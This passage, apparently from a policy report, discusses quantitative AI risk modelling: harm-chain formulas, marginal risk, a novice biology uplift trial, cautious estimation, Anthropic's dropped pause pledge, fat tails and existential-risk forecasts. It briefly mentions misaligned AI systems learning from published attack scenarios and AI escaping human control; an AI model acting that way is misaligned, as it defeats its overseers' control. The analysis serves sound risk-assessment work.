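A high capability score shows that a model could help an attacker. It doesn't show how many attackers there are, how often they try or how much damage they do, and policymakers need all of this to compare the harm from a release with the cost of preventing it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the calculation into four factors. For each kind of attack they estimate the number of attackers, $A$, the number of attempts each makes in a year, $t$, the chance that an attempt succeeds, $p$, and the damage from a success, $D$. The expected harm per year is then

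$$H = A \times t \times p \times D$$

Policymakers can use the same formula to estimate marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. They calculate the harm once with existing tools (marked 0) and once with the new model as well (marked 1), and subtract:

$$\Delta H = A_1 t_1 p_1 D_1 - A_0 t_0 p_0 D_0$$

The figures in this example are invented.

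| Factor | Existing tools | With the new model |
|---|---|---|
| People who might attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that each one tries in a year | 2% | 3% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 2% |
| Damage from a success | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $30 million |

The marginal risk is $20 million a year. If the model only doubled the chance of success, it would add $10 million, and if it only encouraged more attempts, it would add $5 million. The other $5 million arises because the extra attempts also have the higher chance of success. A capability test could at best help estimate the change in the success rate, which alone accounts for half the marginal risk.

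*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of them. All four factors contributed to the increase, and none dominated. The study advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

The chance of success is usually a product too, because an attacker has to complete several stages in turn. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the chances of getting through each stage. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of completing each of four stages and a 2% chance of completing a fifth. The whole attack then succeeds about 0.8% of the time. A model that makes the four easy stages certain raises this to 2%, while a model that raises the hard stage to 20% raises it to about 8%. But the average success rate across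 the five stages would rise by 16 percentage points with the first model and by less than 4 with the second, so a tester who looked only at the average would misjudge which model adds more risk.

Few of these numbers come from records. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each factor, then use a computer to draw values from those ranges thousands of times and calculate the harm each time. Policymakers can use the resulting distribution to find, for example, the chance that annual damage exceeds $1 billion. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses both historical cases and expert judgement to convert capability test results into risk estimates.

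Even the harm that already occurs is hard to measure. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. If AI added 2% to the global total, the extra harm could be from $2 billion to $20 billion a year. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to support any number. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that numerical risk scores can create a false sense of precision. They found that the leading AI companies mostly use capability thresholds to decide which risks to accept.

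### Choosing the baseline

Marginal risk depends heavily on what attackers can already use. Suppose a rival's model is already public and, with it available, 2.8% of potential attackers attempt an attack each year and 1.9% of attempts succeed. The expected harm is then $26.6 million before the new model comes out, so the new model adds only $3.4 million, although the total is still $30 million.

A series of releases can therefore add a lot of risk even though each adds little. If ten releases each raise expected harm by $2 million, the total rises by $20 million, yet every developer can truthfully say that its own release made almost no difference. Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a developer deciding about one release, but a government deciding how much to spend on defences needs to know the total.

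Google DeepMind avoids this drift by fixing the baseline. According to Anterola and colleagues, its cyberattack threshold is based on the additional expected harm compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's "High" cybersecurity threshold is based on what a model can do and has no baseline. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, for instance if it could carry out serious attacks but few people were likely to use it for that.

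### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Researchers can measure one factor, the chance of success with and without AI, by experiment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use both the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

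The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Other results favoured the AI group. About 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached that step. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubling it. Because so few people finished,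 the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

A null result like this is compatible with a high capability score, because the two measure different things. OpenAI's gpt-oss study tested the most a skilled team could get out of a model, while Hong and colleagues measured what novices got out of several. A novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. The models also often gave incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. A determined attacker might use the models better, and the models have improved since mid-2025.

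The trial doesn't confirm a capability score either. The modest benefits it found could come from models that know a great deal but explain it badly, or from models that know only the basics. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so success would not have shown that a participant could build a virus alone. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

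A policymaker can still use the results in the harm chain to produce an estimate for a cost-benefit analysis. The pooled analysis put the ratio for completing all three core tasks at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the same ratio applied to the invented example and the number of attempts stayed the same, the success rate would rise from 1% to 1.32% and expected harm would rise by $3.2 million a year. Across the interval, the change in expected harm ranges from a reduction of $3.1 million to an increase of $13.5 million a year. Engineers who have to stop the most skilled attacker would learn little from this estimate.

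Hong and colleagues also compared the outcome with forecasts made before the results were known. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both forecasts were much too high, and the predicted gap of 15 percentage points did not appear.

### Why forecasters should not add caution

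A forecaster who fears a catastrophe may be tempted to report a higher probability than they believe, in case they are wrong. Scoring rules penalise this. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Someone who believes the probability is $q$ but reports $r$ should expect a score of

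$$q(1-r)^2+(1-q)r^2 = q(1-q)+(r-q)^2$$

The forecaster can't change $q(1-q)$, which reflects the uncertainty of the event. Reporting $r$ instead of $q$ adds $(r-q)^2$ to the expected score, so the best strategy is to report $q$. Someone who believes a disaster has a 1% probability and says so expects a score of 0.0099. If they report 10% instead, the expected score rises to 0.0180.

Inflated forecasts also lead to worse decisions. A safeguard that costs $5 million and would prevent a $100 million loss is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 5%. If the probability is really 1%, the safeguard saves only $1 million on average, but a forecaster who reports 10% makes it look worth $10 million. A policymaker who wants to be cautious can treat the loss as two or three times as bad as its dollar value. But if the forecaster has already raised the probability out of caution without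 saying so, the policymaker counts caution twice. And if several forecasters each raise it by a different amount, nobody can compare their numbers.

The Brier score barely penalises forecasters for understating rare risks. If someone believes the probability of a disaster is 1% but reports 0.1%, their expected score worsens by only 0.000081, a hundredth of the penalty for reporting 10%. A forecaster can therefore dismiss rare disasters and still score well. A logarithmic score gives forecasters more reason to take small probabilities seriously, because it penalises them heavily when something happens that they had called nearly impossible. Both scores reward honest reporting, but a good Brier score on everyday questions is weak evidence that someone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

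### How cautious assumptions compound

Risk assessors can be tempted to make a cautious assumption at every step of a calculation. In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser criticised American regulators for doing this when they assessed chemicals that might cause cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) looked for a "plausible upper bound" on the risk. To estimate the greatest risk to any individual, for example, it assumed that somebody spent their whole life at the most polluted spot and never went indoors.

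Each such assumption may look prudent, but the errors multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and the assessor uses twice the expected value for each, the estimate is 32 times the expected risk.

Assessors often choose the 95th percentile, which the true value has a 1-in-20 chance of exceeding. Suppose they do this for $n$ independent factors with equal spread, each of them lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The probability that the true product exceeds their estimate is

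$$1-\Phi(1.645\sqrt{n})$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For one factor, this is 1 in 20. For two factors it is 1 in 100, and for five it is about 1 in 8,500. Someone who knew only that the assessor had used 95th percentiles throughout might take the result for a 1-in-20 upper bound.

The size of the exaggeration depends on the spread of each factor. If the 95th percentile of each factor is five times its median, the cautious estimate for five factors is 3,125 times the product of the medians and about 285 times the mean. The harm chain for AI also multiplies factors together, so an assessor who assumed many attackers, frequent attempts, easy success and severe damage would exaggerate the expected harm in the same way.

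Upper-bound estimates can rank risks in the wrong order because they exaggerate most where knowledge is poorest. In an example by Nichols and Zeckhauser, substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B. If assessors overstate the risk from A by a factor of two and the risk from B by a factor of ten, B looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and regulators control B instead of A.

When the EPA decided in 1985 to cut the amount of lead in petrol, critics warned that the change would increase emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA had estimated the harm from benzene by extrapolating from workers whose exposure was more than 1,000 times higher than the public's, but for lead it had counted only harm that studies had documented at or near existing levels. This biased the comparison against the new rule, which survived partly because even the inflated estimate for benzene was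 small.

AI policy could go wrong in the same way. There are records of cybercrime but so far none of AI-assisted biological attacks, so an assessor who used upper bounds for both would probably exaggerate the biological risk more. The biological risk may still be larger, but the assessor couldn't establish that by comparing upper bounds.

Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend using the mean risk estimate. Suppose scientists think there is a 90% chance that a chemical causes cancer in 1 person in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it does so in 10 in 100,000. The mean is about 2 in 100,000, which is a fifth of the upper bound but nearly twice the most likely figure. Policymakers can still be cautious in their decisions. Homeowners often pay $200 to insure against an expected loss of $100 without having to believe that their house will burn down. Belzer (2012), in *Risk Assessment, Safety Assessment,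 and the Estimation of Regulatory Benefits*, adds that when assessors build policy choices into their estimates, decision-makers can no longer separate the science from the value judgements.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to leave a safety margin when they compare a risk with the acceptable limit, to allow for problems such as tests that don't draw out a model's full capabilities. The researchers found that companies' own frameworks often have no such margin.

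### Finkel's defence of prudence

Adam Finkel, an American risk researcher, defended some of this prudence in an article based on a 1989 paper. He accepted that cautious estimates can distort priorities, and that multiplying five of them makes the result very unlikely to be too low. But he objected that critics considered only how unlikely the high values were, not how high they could be. In a sample of 5,000 homes in Pennsylvania, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per litre, although only about 20% of the homes had more than that. A few homes with very high levels pulled up the average.

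The same is true of the five lognormal factors. The mean of their product is about 11 times the median, and the true value has only about a one-in-seven chance of exceeding the mean. An estimate can therefore be right on average even though it is probably too high. Being right on average is a good reason to prefer the mean to the most likely value, as Nichols and Zeckhauser do, but it can't justify an estimate 285 times the mean.

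Finkel's argument about omissions is harder to answer. Risk assessments often ignored indirect exposure, such as breathing in chemicals that evaporate from hot shower water, and assumed that everyone was equally susceptible to cancer. Cautious assumptions elsewhere might make up for these omissions. Estimates of harm from AI have similar gaps, since nine scenarios can't cover every kind of cyberattack and a tested capability is only a lower bound on what an attacker could get from the model. An assessor who multiplies best guesses for a short list of attacks will probably underestimate the total harm. Inflating those guesses is a poor remedy because nobody can tell whether the errors cancel out. The assessor can instead add a separate allowance for what the list leaves out, which others can see and dispute.

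He also argued that the cautious methods were not always as cautious as they looked. One research group had compared predictions from animal tests with human cancer data for some of the roughly two dozen substances with both kinds of data, and found that the cautious predictions were about right on average. He pointed out that a "best estimate" also contains a value judgement about how bad it is to err in each direction.

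Finkel proposed publishing the whole distribution and choosing the degree of caution openly. The EPA once lowered its estimate for the solvent methylene chloride by a factor of nine. According to an uncertainty analysis he cites, the agency should instead have raised it by a factor of 1.5 if it wanted to keep a 95th-percentile estimate. Nichols and Zeckhauser also wanted scientists to report a range with probabilities, so the two sides mainly disagree about which number in that range should guide policy.

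### Schneier and Sunstein on worst-case policy

In his 2010 essay, Schneier argued that worst-case thinking ignores half of the costs and benefits and can support any position. He also objected that it requires people who propose something to prove that a nightmare scenario is impossible, which nobody can do, and that it rewards ignorance, because the less people know, the more they can imagine. He thought worst-case thinking could cause the harm it was meant to prevent, for example if a government attacked another country because it felt unable to wait for evidence of a threat.

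Some readers disagreed in the comments. One mentioned the oil spill then spreading in the Gulf of Mexico and said the industry had dismissed as unthinkable something that was perhaps inevitable. Another argued that nobody has a probability distribution for a unique event and that inventing one is worse than admitting ignorance, citing the models banks had used to price mortgage investments before the financial crisis. This is a serious problem for expected-case reasoning, but it doesn't justify treating the worst case as certain. Planners can use a wide range of probabilities and check whether the decision changes, as Brown and Cox did with the attacker's knowledge.

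A third reader, who agreed with Schneier, used earthquakes as an example. Engineers assess risk from records of past earthquakes and use it to decide what forces buildings in each area must withstand. Worst-case thinking would instead require every building in the United States to survive the strongest earthquake anyone could imagine, which would make construction unaffordable in most of the country. A design-basis threat is similar to a risk-based building code, but it specifies the attackers that defenses must withstand.

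Schneier also wrote that anyone who proposes a change should have to justify it. This rule does little to settle debates about AI policy, because releasing a powerful model and passing a new law against releasing one are both changes.

Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance at all. That version requires regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He did not object to weak versions, such as the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which governments should not use scientific uncertainty to justify postponing cost-effective environmental protection.

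But every option poses some such risk. A nuclear power station might have an accident, but a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. Long trials protect patients from dangerous drugs but also delay useful drugs for patients who need them. Taken literally, the strong principle therefore forbids both building the power station and banning it. Sunstein thinks people believe the principle gives guidance only because they overlook some of the risks. For instance, they mind losses more than missed gains, and they pay most attention to dangers that come easily to mind. A rule against any AI release that might cause serious harm would have the same problem, because withholding a model that finds software flaws might leave defenders unable to fix them in time.

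One reply is that few governments apply the principle in this form. The European Commission's guidelines call for measures proportionate to the chosen level of protection, and for examining the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. Sunstein himself calls the guidelines "generally quite sensible". He also cites a collection of cases, including asbestos, in which governments reacted too slowly to real dangers. If governments usually act too late, a push towards caution could improve their decisions even if the principle behind it is incoherent. But it could make their decisions worse when the neglected danger comes from the precaution itself.

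Sunstein's argument doesn't defeat worst-case reasoning as a whole, because minimax always selects an option, though not always a good one. (Whether catastrophic or irreversible losses deserve extra weight is a separate question.)

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Comparing an action with what would happen otherwise can also be a reason to abandon a precaution. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and included a commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain the model would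 be safe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that pledge. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe". On this reasoning, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

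This is a marginal-risk argument in which the precaution itself might add risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic's models create 2 units of expected harm a year and its rivals' models create 20. If Anthropic pauses, its own 2 units disappear, but it also loses its influence on the rest of the industry, and the harm from its rivals rises to 23. The pause therefore raises the total from 22 to 23. If the harm from its rivals rose only to 21, the pause would reduce the total by 1. If it rose to 23 but the pause also had a 20% chance of persuading rivals to slow down, which would prevent 10 units of harm, the expected total would again be 21.

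The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on how much influence Anthropic has and how its rivals would react. Nobody can measure either with much confidence, and a company that loses money by pausing has a reason to choose the estimates that favour continuing.

Every other developer can make the same argument. Each may be right that pausing alone would achieve little, so nobody pauses, even if all of them would prefer that everyone did. Anthropic acknowledges this when it describes safety as "a collective action problem", a phrase that Anterola and colleagues quote.

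In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and some have concluded that safety commitments from AI companies are worthless. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

The criticism identifies a loss that is easy to leave out of the calculation. A pledge to pause makes a difference only if the company keeps it when continuing looks better. According to Semafor, a board member compared the old approach to tying oneself to the mast, as Ulysses did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. If Anthropic reconsiders its promises whenever the expected benefits change, competitors and governments have less reason to rely on them, and it becomes harder to persuade rivals to make their own. An expected-case comparison should count that loss, but it is even harder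 to estimate than the company's influence.

Anthropic (2026) presented the new policy as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, not as a retreat. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, still provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review. Outsiders can use the reports to check the company's estimates, but a published estimate does not by itself oblige anyone to stop. Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that would apply to every company and that outsiders could audit. A company that paused would then have less reason to fear that its rivals would carry on, but only if some authority could enforce the thresholds.

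## When policy should give extra weight to the worst outcomes

A policymaker who minimises expected loss may still have to think mostly about disasters. Suppose a policy leads to one of three losses.

| Loss | Probability | Contribution to the mean | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.99 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 0.9 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 98% |

The most likely loss is 1, but the mean is about 102, and nearly all of it comes from a disaster that almost never happens. Doubling the estimate of the most likely loss raises the mean by about 1, while doubling the estimated probability of the disaster raises it by about 100. Analysts should therefore spend most of their effort on the disaster. Past experience will not help them much. If the policy carries this risk every year, there is about a 90% chance that a century passes without the disaster, and the records will then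 show an average loss of about 2 a year.

Expected-case reasoning needs no special rule in this example, because the disaster is so large that it already accounts for most of the expected loss. The arguments for giving the worst outcomes extra weight apply when analysts cannot estimate the tail (the rare, extreme end of the distribution of losses) or do not know which outcomes belong in it.

### Fat tails

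The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known argument of this kind, about climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) calls a tail fat if its probabilities fall more slowly than exponentially as outcomes become more extreme. The table compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed curve for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The figures come from his lecture *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011).

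| Warming of at least | Fat-tailed curve | Thin-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

The two probability curves agree at 3°C and 4.5°C, but warming of 10°C or more is about 20,000 times as likely on the fat-tailed curve as on the thin-tailed one. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011) compares how fast probability falls with how fast damage rises as warming becomes more extreme.

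Weitzman argued that limited evidence fattens the tails of a probability distribution. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve. If scientists know its spread exactly, the probability of a value at least five standard errors above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If they have to estimate the spread from five observations, the probability is about 1 in 270, because the true spread may be much larger than their estimate. More observations would make the tail thinner, but scientists can't observe many catastrophes.

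He combined this with a standard formula for how welfare depends on consumption, $c$:

$$U(c)=\frac{c^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha},\qquad \alpha>1$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how strongly people dislike risk. As consumption approaches zero, welfare falls without limit. If the tail is fat enough, the expected loss of welfare is infinite, and society should apparently give up almost everything for a tiny reduction in the risk. Weitzman called this result the Dismal Theorem. He proposed putting a very large but finite value on avoiding the end of civilisation, much as governments put a value on preventing one death, and did not recommend acting on the theorem literally. With a finite value, cost-benefit analysis gives an answer, but one that depends heavily on that value and on how far into the tail the analysts look.

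William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, replied that a fat tail is not enough to produce an infinite loss. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, supposes that the probability density of very low consumption is proportional to $c^k$, where a smaller $k$ means a fatter tail. Multiplying this by the welfare formula gives a quantity proportional to $c^{k+1-\alpha}$, and its total near zero is finite only if

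$$2+k-\alpha>0$$

With $k=1.5$ and $\alpha=2.5$, the expected loss is finite. With $k=1$ and $\alpha=3.5$, it is infinite. The tail is fat in both cases.

Nordhaus also objected to the welfare formula itself. A society that accepted it would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in $10^{1,000,000}$, and no society behaves like that. He added that the theorem leaves out policy. If nothing can stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect what a government does, however much damage they would cause.

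Nordhaus suggested testing how much the tail matters by including rarer and rarer events in the analysis. Planners who ignore earthquakes rarer than once in a century might ban building within 100 metres of a fault. They can then repeat the analysis with earthquakes that happen once in a thousand years, then once in ten thousand. The distance will usually stop changing much. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, there is no best policy. For climate change, Nordhaus looked at past collapses in consumption and found that their tail did not seem fat enough for the Dismal Theorem to apply. He concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun", but agreed that rare events are sometimes extremely important.

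The two economists are closer than the dispute suggests, since Weitzman also ended up with a finite loss. What remains is how much the limit on the loss matters, and that depends on the tail. Suppose every loss is at least 1 and the probability of a loss above $x$ is $x^{-a}$. If nothing can cost more than $M$, the mean is

$$1+\int_1^M x^{-a}\,dx$$

| Tail | Mean if the limit is 1,000 | Limit of 1 million | Limit of 1 billion |
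|---|---|---|---|
| $a=2$ | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| $a=1$ | 7.9 | 14.8 | 21.7 |
| $a=0.5$ | 62 | 1,999 | 63,245 |

Analysts can ignore the argument about how bad the worst case could be when $a$ is 2, but their conclusions depend almost entirely on it when $a$ is 0.5. Nobody has records of AI catastrophes from which to estimate $a$, so AI policymakers can't settle the matter with data the way Nordhaus tried to for climate.

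Navaie assumes that AI risk is fat-tailed and concludes that a safety claim should require more evidence when the possible failure is more severe and harder to reverse. Expected-case reasoning supports a similar rule even without a fat tail. If a failure would do a thousand times more damage, its probability has to be a thousand times lower to keep the expected loss the same. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent tests without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.001% takes about 300,000. Developers therefore can't rely on repeated testing alone for the most severe failures.

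### When maximin is reasonable

Some philosophers think planners should sometimes set probabilities aside. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls discussed maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome (the same as minimax when outcomes are losses). He thought it was unsuitable for most decisions, but made sense when people have little reason to trust any probability estimate, care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees, and would risk results they could hardly accept by choosing another option. Stephen Gardiner used these conditions in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) to say when precaution is justified, and added that the feared outcomes must be realistic, which prevents people from changing the decision by inventing a disaster.

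The economist John Harsanyi attacked maximin in 1975 with the example of someone with a dull, badly paid job in New York who gets a much better offer in Chicago. They would have to fly there, and the plane might crash, so under maximin they should stay in New York. Rawls could reply that his conditions don't hold here, because people have good estimates of the risk of flying and this person cares a great deal about the better job.

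Harsanyi's more general objection is that someone who follows maximin acts as though the worst outcome were nearly certain. In the earlier release example, withholding the model meant a loss of 80 units and had the smallest expected loss only if the probability of an attacker was above about 79%. A company that withheld the model to be safe would therefore be acting as if the probability were that high, which it may have no reason to believe.

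Rawls's conditions would not support maximin in that case either, since the company would give up a lot by withholding the model. Suppose instead that the company would lose only 2 units by withholding it. Withholding would then always be better than guarded release, which loses at least 5 units, and better than open release if the probability of an attacker were above 0.2%. A planner who ignored the probabilities would lose at most 2 units by being wrong. Maximin is easiest to defend in cases like this, where expected-case reasoning would recommend the same option for almost any plausible probability.

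### Harms that nobody has listed

Gardiner's condition requires planners to know which outcomes are realistic. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that for the most advanced AI, nobody can list all the serious harms in advance. By contrast, regulators assessing a new drug know that it might damage the liver and what liver damage looks like, so they mainly need to estimate how often it will happen. People also tend to assume that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen.

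Carpenter and colleagues propose a method based on American terrorism insurance. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asks insurers what they would lose in attacks that have never taken place. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. The scenario specifies the amounts of explosive and caesium and the wind direction, and insurers estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

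For AI, one team would write detailed scenarios like this. A separate group of insurance underwriters would then estimate how often each kind of event would happen and how much it would cost. The first team would add the results to a running estimate of the total risk, publish it and write another scenario. If scenario $k$ happens $\lambda_k$ times a year with an average loss of $\xi_k$, it adds $\lambda_k\xi_k$ to the expected annual loss. Analysts who do not use the method might still think of the scenario, with probability $\pi_k$. On average they would miss

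$$\sum_k (1-\pi_k)\,\lambda_k\,\xi_k$$

In an invented example, one scenario has a 1-in-500 chance each year and would cost $10 billion, while another has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year and would cost $500 billion. Together they add $70 million a year to the expected loss. If analysts have a 30% chance of thinking of each scenario, they would miss $49 million of this on average.

Separating writers from underwriters is meant to prevent both overreaction and complacency. A writer can imagine a frightening attack in detail, and an underwriter can still conclude that it is very unlikely. Carpenter and colleagues warn that a scenario in which the world ends does not by itself justify the strictest possible regulation. They also want scenarios to include a point where someone could have prevented the disaster. In their example of a nerve-agent attack on the New York subway, the attacker first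 asks an AI model for help. If the developer monitored for such requests, the authorities could check laboratories for the materials before the attack.

The benefits depend partly on the model's assumption that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. Underwriters cannot check their estimates against events that have not happened, and if they are all too anxious, the method could produce an unjustified ban. The exact bombing in Atlanta has almost no chance of happening, so underwriters have to decide what wider class of attacks it represents without counting the same attack twice. The model also assumes that the average loss is finite, which rules out Weitzman's extreme case.

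Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that real attacks may come in clusters, and that attackers or misaligned AI systems could learn from published scenarios, so some scenarios might have to stay secret. They add that analysts who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident about those they have missed. Still, the method at least gives policymakers a list of scenarios that others can extend and estimates that others can dispute.

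### Estimates of existential risk

The disagreement about probabilities is greatest for existential risk from AI, which includes human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of this risk. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there is no comparable set of past events for extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid hitting the Earth, though nobody has seen it happen, because they know how frequent small asteroids are and understand some of the physics, but no similar theory exists for AI.

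That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. A quarter of the experts said 0.25% or less, and another quarter said 12% or more. The median for superforecasters was 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think track records can't show whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never reports a figure below 1%. Reliably showing that this forecaster is worse would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. Someone could therefore exaggerate rare risks for a whole career without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many forecasters do exaggerate the risk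 from AI, partly because people who worry about it are more likely to join the field.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a probability estimate without a method behind it does not justify doing so. If policymakers then treat extinction as infinitely bad, any probability above zero seems to justify any sacrifice, as in Pascal's wager, the argument that a tiny chance of eternal reward is reason enough to believe in God. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development.

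Aryeh Englander, a reader of the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, replied there that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. He agreed that policies should be helpful if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also be helpful if it is high. This objection is strong because a policymaker who refuses to use a probability still has to decide what to do, and doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is low enough.

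Other critics defended the use of probabilities more generally. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused the essay of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and does not require a record of similar events. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, and object only to governments relying on these particular estimates. Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting company Metaculus, argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that such forecasts can be useful for policy. A summary of the piece adds that they make it possible to see who predicts AI progress accurately. That record would help with short-term forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about who is right on extinction.

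A more practical reply, suggested by a commenter on a newsletter by the AI critic Gary Marcus, is to work out first how high the risk would have to be to change what a policymaker does. Suppose a disaster would cost 100,000 units and a precaution removes a tenth of the risk. If the precaution costs 10 units, it is worth taking when the probability of disaster is above 0.1%, so people who believe 0.38%, 3% or 12% should all support it. If it costs 5,000 units, the threshold is 50% and they should all reject it. They would disagree only about precautions whose thresholds fall between their estimates, such as one that costs 500 units and has a threshold of 5%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% would reject even the 10-unit precaution, so this approach reduces the disagreement without removing it.

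Policymakers also need to know which average a forecaster is reporting. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates estimates a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control, but warns that means are misleading when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. The mean is still the right figure for a single decision about precautions, as it was for chemical risks, but the spread shows how valuable it would be to learn more before choosing an expensive policy.

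### Rules between the mean and the maximum

A policymaker who has reasonable probabilities but wants to be especially careful about disasters can use a tail average, the mean of the worst outcomes up to some share of the total probability. In the example at the start of this section, the worst 1% of cases consists of the 0.9% chance of losing 100 and the 0.1% chance of losing 100,000. Their average is

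$$\frac{0.009\times100+0.001\times100{,}000}{0.01}=10{,}090$$

| Share of cases included | Average loss |
|---|---|
| All | 102 |
| Worst 10% | 1,010 |
| Worst 1% | 10,090 |
| Worst 0.1% | 100,000 |

As the share of outcomes being averaged shrinks, the tail average moves from the mean to the maximum loss. Unlike a percentile, it always reflects how bad the worst cases are. The 99.5th-percentile loss here is 100 and would still be 100 if the disaster caused a loss of 100 million, while the average of the worst 1% would rise to about 10 million. But the tail average is even more sensitive than the mean to the probability of the disaster, so it is a poor choice when nobody can estimate that probability.

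In that case, a policymaker can use a set of plausible probability distributions, $\mathcal{P}$, and choose the option whose worst expected loss over the set is smallest:

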